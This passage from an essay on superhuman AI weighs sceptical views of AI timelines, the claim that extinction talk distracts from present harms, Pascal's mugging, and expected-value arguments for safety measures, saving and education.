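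Aaronson also disputed Vinge's supposition that superhuman minds would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs. He argued that computers have a ceiling of a kind, because above a fairly low threshold any computer can simulate any other, given enough time. A superior mind might therefore differ from ours mainly in speed, and we could still follow history "by playing it in extreme slow motion". But being able to check every step is not the same as understanding the whole.

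### Williams's speed and scale

Dan Williams wrote his essay two days after that proof appeared, so he had to defend his scepticism against much stronger evidence. The people he affectionately calls crazy predict imminent self-improvement, superintelligence and transformation. Williams argues for what he calls "responsible AI scepticism", which accepts the direction of these predictions and disputes only their speed and scale.

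A responsible sceptic, as Williams uses the term, thinks that self-improvement may be slower, superintelligence patchier and less powerful, and social change more gradual than enthusiasts expect. Such a sceptic doesn't call today's models fancy autocomplete, announce that deep learning is about to hit a wall, or suppose that human abilities have some mysterious basis that no machine could reproduce. Williams leans towards this sceptical view but says he knows of no conclusive argument for it, so its holders have to admit that the enthusiasts might be right.

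His first reason is the general one that crazy things rarely happen, and the enthusiasts predict the largest and fastest transformation in history within a few years. This justifies starting with a low probability for the next few years. The argument is weaker over a lifetime, because there are many more years for it to happen and because a transformation spread over several decades would be less of a break with the past. Davidson's method is one way to turn the same instinct into a number, and even with so little evidence, he arrived at 20% for the century.

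Accepting that AI is heading towards superhuman ability does not commit anyone to a particular rate. If an enthusiast expects a 20% chance each year and a sceptic cuts that to 2%, the sceptic's chance over sixty years is still 70%. A sceptic who thinks that judgement, robots and institutions will each delay progress for generations might say 0.1% a year, which gives 6% over the same period. Both sceptics could describe themselves as responsible and doubting only the speed, but only the first expects today's young people to live to see a superhuman machine.

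## Does doubt about the date justify ignoring the possibility?

A sceptic who gives superhuman AI a 6% chance of arriving within sixty years may still have reason to prepare for it. Most homeowners expect that their house will never burn down, but they insure it because a fire would cost far more than the premium. Conversely, someone who is almost sure that superhuman AI will arrive has no reason to prepare if nothing they could do would help. The decision depends on the probability, the stakes, the resources preparation would take and how well it would work.

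### The distraction argument

Many critics also think that preparing for superhuman AI takes attention and money away from addressing the harm that AI already does. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) adds that exaggerated claims about AI have encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* argues that talk of superintelligence crowds out ordinary questions, such as who checks an AI system's output and who is accountable when it fails.

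AI researchers made a similar complaint long before ChatGPT. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel of leading researchers to consider the field's long-term future. Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. Its members thought that the public, futurists and science-fiction writers tended to "dwell on radical long-term outcomes". They wanted researchers to explain why such outcomes were unlikely and to direct attention to nearer problems, such as privacy and the risk that criminals would put AI into malware.

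But the panel did not recommend ignoring the possibility. Its members saw value in research on how to verify what complex systems will do, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" to help people study how likely one was. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the panel as the root of that much longer study.

Thorstad opens his case against an intelligence explosion with the panel's complaint, and suggests concentrating on problems with better evidence, such as bias and disruption to jobs. He observes that belief in the singularity has helped move charitable money from global health to preventing an AI catastrophe. He also considers windfall clauses, which would require technology companies to share profits above a certain level. He thinks these clauses are among the most important policies in the world if an explosion is coming,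 and still matter but are less urgent if it isn't.

Thorstad gives two reasons to delay safety work if superhuman AI is far off. Later generations will know more and have more money to spend on the problem. And safety methods designed for today's AI may be useless for whatever replaces it, just as methods for the old logic-based programs might do little for neural networks. Both reasons are good if superhuman AI is a century away, but weaker if it could arrive in twenty or thirty years without an intelligence explosion, a possibility his argument about growth rates doesn't rule out.

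### Does one worry crowd out another?

The distraction argument combines a factual claim, that attention moves from present harms to distant ones, with a judgement that it should stay on the present ones. The factual claim is easier to test than the judgement, which depends on how serious each danger is.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times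 so that they would differ in content but not tone.

Headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such threats by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and by a smaller, statistically uncertain amount in the third.

Only the second study showed a sign of distraction. People's ratings of how much present harms would matter fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses (P = 0.051). In the larger third study, the same rating rose by 0.11 points, which was not distinguishable from no change. In all three studies, people remained more worried about present harms than about existential ones.

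This is good evidence against the idea that each person has a fixed amount of worry to divide up. It is much weaker evidence about institutions, because the participants were not awarding research grants or drafting laws. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes this point and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with the coverage that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026.

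In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) use examples, not an experiment, to assess whether talk of extinction distracts institutions from present harms. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year as talk of extinction grew, but they think ChatGPT caused both. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, but concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing bias from training data helps with a present harm but might do nothing to control a superintelligence. The paper is not a neutral source, since one contributor works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development. Its examples show that politicians can address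 present harms while others talk about extinction, but not how much more they would have done without that talk.

Fear of extinction may draw less public attention than other concerns anyway. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Campaigners who want rules for advanced AI might therefore do better to talk about present harms.

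### Why a modest probability can be enough

The philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that dismissive critics overlook a basic rule of safety: the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency departments follow this rule when they examine many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is much worse than a false alarm.

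Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a catastrophic failure risk of 1 in 100,000 launches, while NASA engineers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100. For a technology that could threaten everyone, Price suggests a standard at least as strict as commercial aviation's, which he puts at roughly one serious accident in ten million flights.

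He concludes that someone who wants to investigate a possible catastrophe needs to show only that it isn't extremely unlikely, whereas someone who wants to set it aside needs to be extremely sure it won't happen. This is a persuasive reason to investigate, but it doesn't justify any particular measure, because a measure can be expensive or useless however terrible the danger is.

### Pascal's mugging

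Price's rule seems to have an absurd consequence. If a big enough disaster justifies attention at any probability, anyone can justify a demand for our money by describing one. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem in his 2007 blog post *Pascal's Mugging*. The name refers to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes it rational to believe in God.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger has magical powers and will keep his word is 1 in 10 quadrillion. The wallet's contents are worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. The expected return is 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

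Hardly anyone thinks Pascal should pay, but it is difficult to say which step in his reasoning is wrong. If he had named a lower probability, the mugger could have promised more. Yudkowsky pointed out that someone can describe an unimaginably large number in a few symbols, so the size of a promise can grow much faster than its credibility shrinks. One reply is that keeping the wallet carries an equally tiny chance of an equally large reward, so the two cancel out. Another is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, but any cut-off seems arbitrary.

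A 10% chance is different because acting on it can be justified without an astronomical stake. At 10%, a measure that costs 1 unit and always works is worth buying if the loss it would prevent exceeds 10 units. At Pascal's odds, the loss would have to exceed 10 quadrillion units. People routinely act on 10% risks without paradox, and no sensible cut-off for ignoring small probabilities would exclude them. Evidence can also move a 10% estimate up or down, whereas Pascal couldn't learn from anything he observed in the alley whether his estimate was wrong by a factor of a thousand.

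Some well-known estimates of catastrophe are in this range. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* cites the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who put the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next decade at more than 10%. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* gives Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 10–20%. Far lower estimates are still too high for a Pascal's mugging. Suppose there is a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2050, which is roughly the Forecasting Research Institute panel's estimate, and a 5% chance that it then leads to something like extinction, which was the median answer in a survey of researchers that Hoes and Gilardi cite. Multiplying the two gives 2%, about 200 trillion times Pascal's figure.

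Philip Ball replies in Prospect that the real argument against such claims is about their framing, not their numbers. He may be right that the industry has too much influence over the debate. But doing nothing is also a choice, and it is sensible for a government only if the risk is low enough. Price notes that such decisions usually rely on imprecise and disputed probabilities.

The mugger's argument can still apply in a subtler form, however. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks a descendant of Pascal's for a pint of beer, appealing to the infinitesimal chance that an everyday action could affect humanity's whole future. Similarly, superhuman AI might have a 10% chance of causing a disaster while one person's donation has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing it. A decision should depend on how much the action would change the outcome. A large government programme could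 plausibly change the odds noticeably, but the case for a single donation might rely on the same kind of arithmetic as the mugger's.

### A measure that costs 1 and saves 100

Suppose a measure costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 100 units, but only if superhuman AI arrives within the measure's useful life. If the chance of that is *p*, the expected benefit is 100*p*, so the measure breaks even at *p* = 1%. If the measure works only one time in ten, the expected benefit falls to 10*p* and it breaks even at 10%.

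The table applies this to a measure that lasts ten years. The last two columns give the expected benefit minus the cost.

| Chance of arrival each year | Chance within ten years | Measure always works | Measure works one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0 | −0.9 |
| 0.5% | 5% | 3.9 | −0.5 |
| 2% | 18% | 17.3 | 0.8 |
| 5% | 40% | 39.1 | 3.0 |

People whose estimates of the yearly chance differ fifty-fold can still agree on the reliable measure, since even the most sceptical would lose nothing by taking it. They will disagree about the unreliable one, which is worth taking only if the yearly chance is above about 1%. Thorstad's warning that today's safety methods may not fit future AI is a reason to move a measure from the third column to the fourth. A measure also moves to the fourth column if superhuman AI would cause the loss in only one case out of ten.

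### What waiting is worth

A measure can pass this test and still be a bad purchase today, because it might be better to wait and learn more. Suppose superhuman AI has a 12% chance of arriving during the measure's useful life, with 2 percentage points of that in the next five years and 10 after that. Buyers can pay now, or wait five years and then decide. The second row of the table assumes that by then they will know for certain whether superhuman AI will arrive during the measure's life. The third row assumes they will learn only whether the remaining chance is 25% or zero, with a 40% chance that it is 25%.

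| | Measure always works | Measure works one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Buy now | 11.0 | 0.2 |
| Wait, then know for certain | 9.9 | 0.9 |
| Wait, then know roughly | 9.6 | 0.6 |

Even if waiting gives buyers perfect information, it is worse than buying now for the reliable measure, though better for the unreliable one. Buyers who wait avoid the cost in nine cases out of ten, saving 0.9 units on average. But they are unprotected if superhuman AI arrives while they wait. A 2% chance of that means an average loss of 2 units with the reliable measure and only 0.2 with the unreliable one.

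In his later slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the AAAI panel had seen "no high urgency for immediate action". Five years after the panel, many AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because computers had begun to see and hear reasonably well. Few had expected this, since many in the field had given up on the neural networks that made it possible. Waiting did little harm because superhuman AI did not arrive in the meantime, but the panel's members could not have known how soon this advance would come.

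The calculation also assumes that the measure is available as soon as someone pays for it. Yampolskiy objects in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) that good safety methods may take longer to develop than the AI itself. If a method takes twenty years to develop, researchers who start ten years before superhuman AI arrives will be too late. Price points out that early decisions can also be hard to reverse, because companies and governments build later systems and rules on them.

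People learn from waiting only if somebody collects evidence in the meantime. Tests like METR's, or the research on verifying complex systems that the panel recommended, cost little compared with a worldwide halt to AI development. They are useful to sceptics too, because they would help show whether the sceptics are right.

### Education and saving

The same reasoning applies to personal plans. A 25-year-old might be tempted to stop saving for retirement because she expects superhuman AI to make money irrelevant soon. Suppose that saving unnecessarily would reduce her enjoyment by 10 units over the years, and that reaching old age without savings she needed would leave her 40 units worse off. She should stop saving only if the chance that her savings will be useless is above 80%. Few forecasters think even human-level AI is that likely to arrive within the next decade or two.

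The arrival of superhuman AI might also make savings more valuable. Thorstad mentions that workers competing with machines might no longer earn even a subsistence wage. People who owned assets would then be much better off than people who had only their labour. Saving is therefore reasonable whether or not superhuman AI comes, while running up debts in the hope of never repaying them works out only if it comes and makes repayment unnecessary.

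The date matters more for a long education. If superhuman AI has a 2% chance of arriving each year, someone who starts eight years of medical training has an 85% chance of finishing before it arrives, and a 57% chance of finishing and then working for twenty years before it arrives. At 5% a year, the figures are 66% and 24%. Hospitals may also keep employing doctors for years afterwards. Training still looks sensible at either rate for someone who wants to be a doctor, but the higher rate strengthens the case for shorter courses and for skills useful in several jobs. A student who wants to leave university to work on AI can ask for a year's leave instead of dropping out, and decide later with more information.

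Thorstad describes a much more extreme bet, which is to have one's brain preserved in the hope that a future superintelligence will revive it. The longer that takes, the more likely the preservation is to fail or the company storing the brain is to go out of business. Some optimists might even choose to be preserved while still alive, hoping for a better result. The procedure is fatal, so anyone who did this because they expected the singularity by 2045 could not change their plans if it came later.
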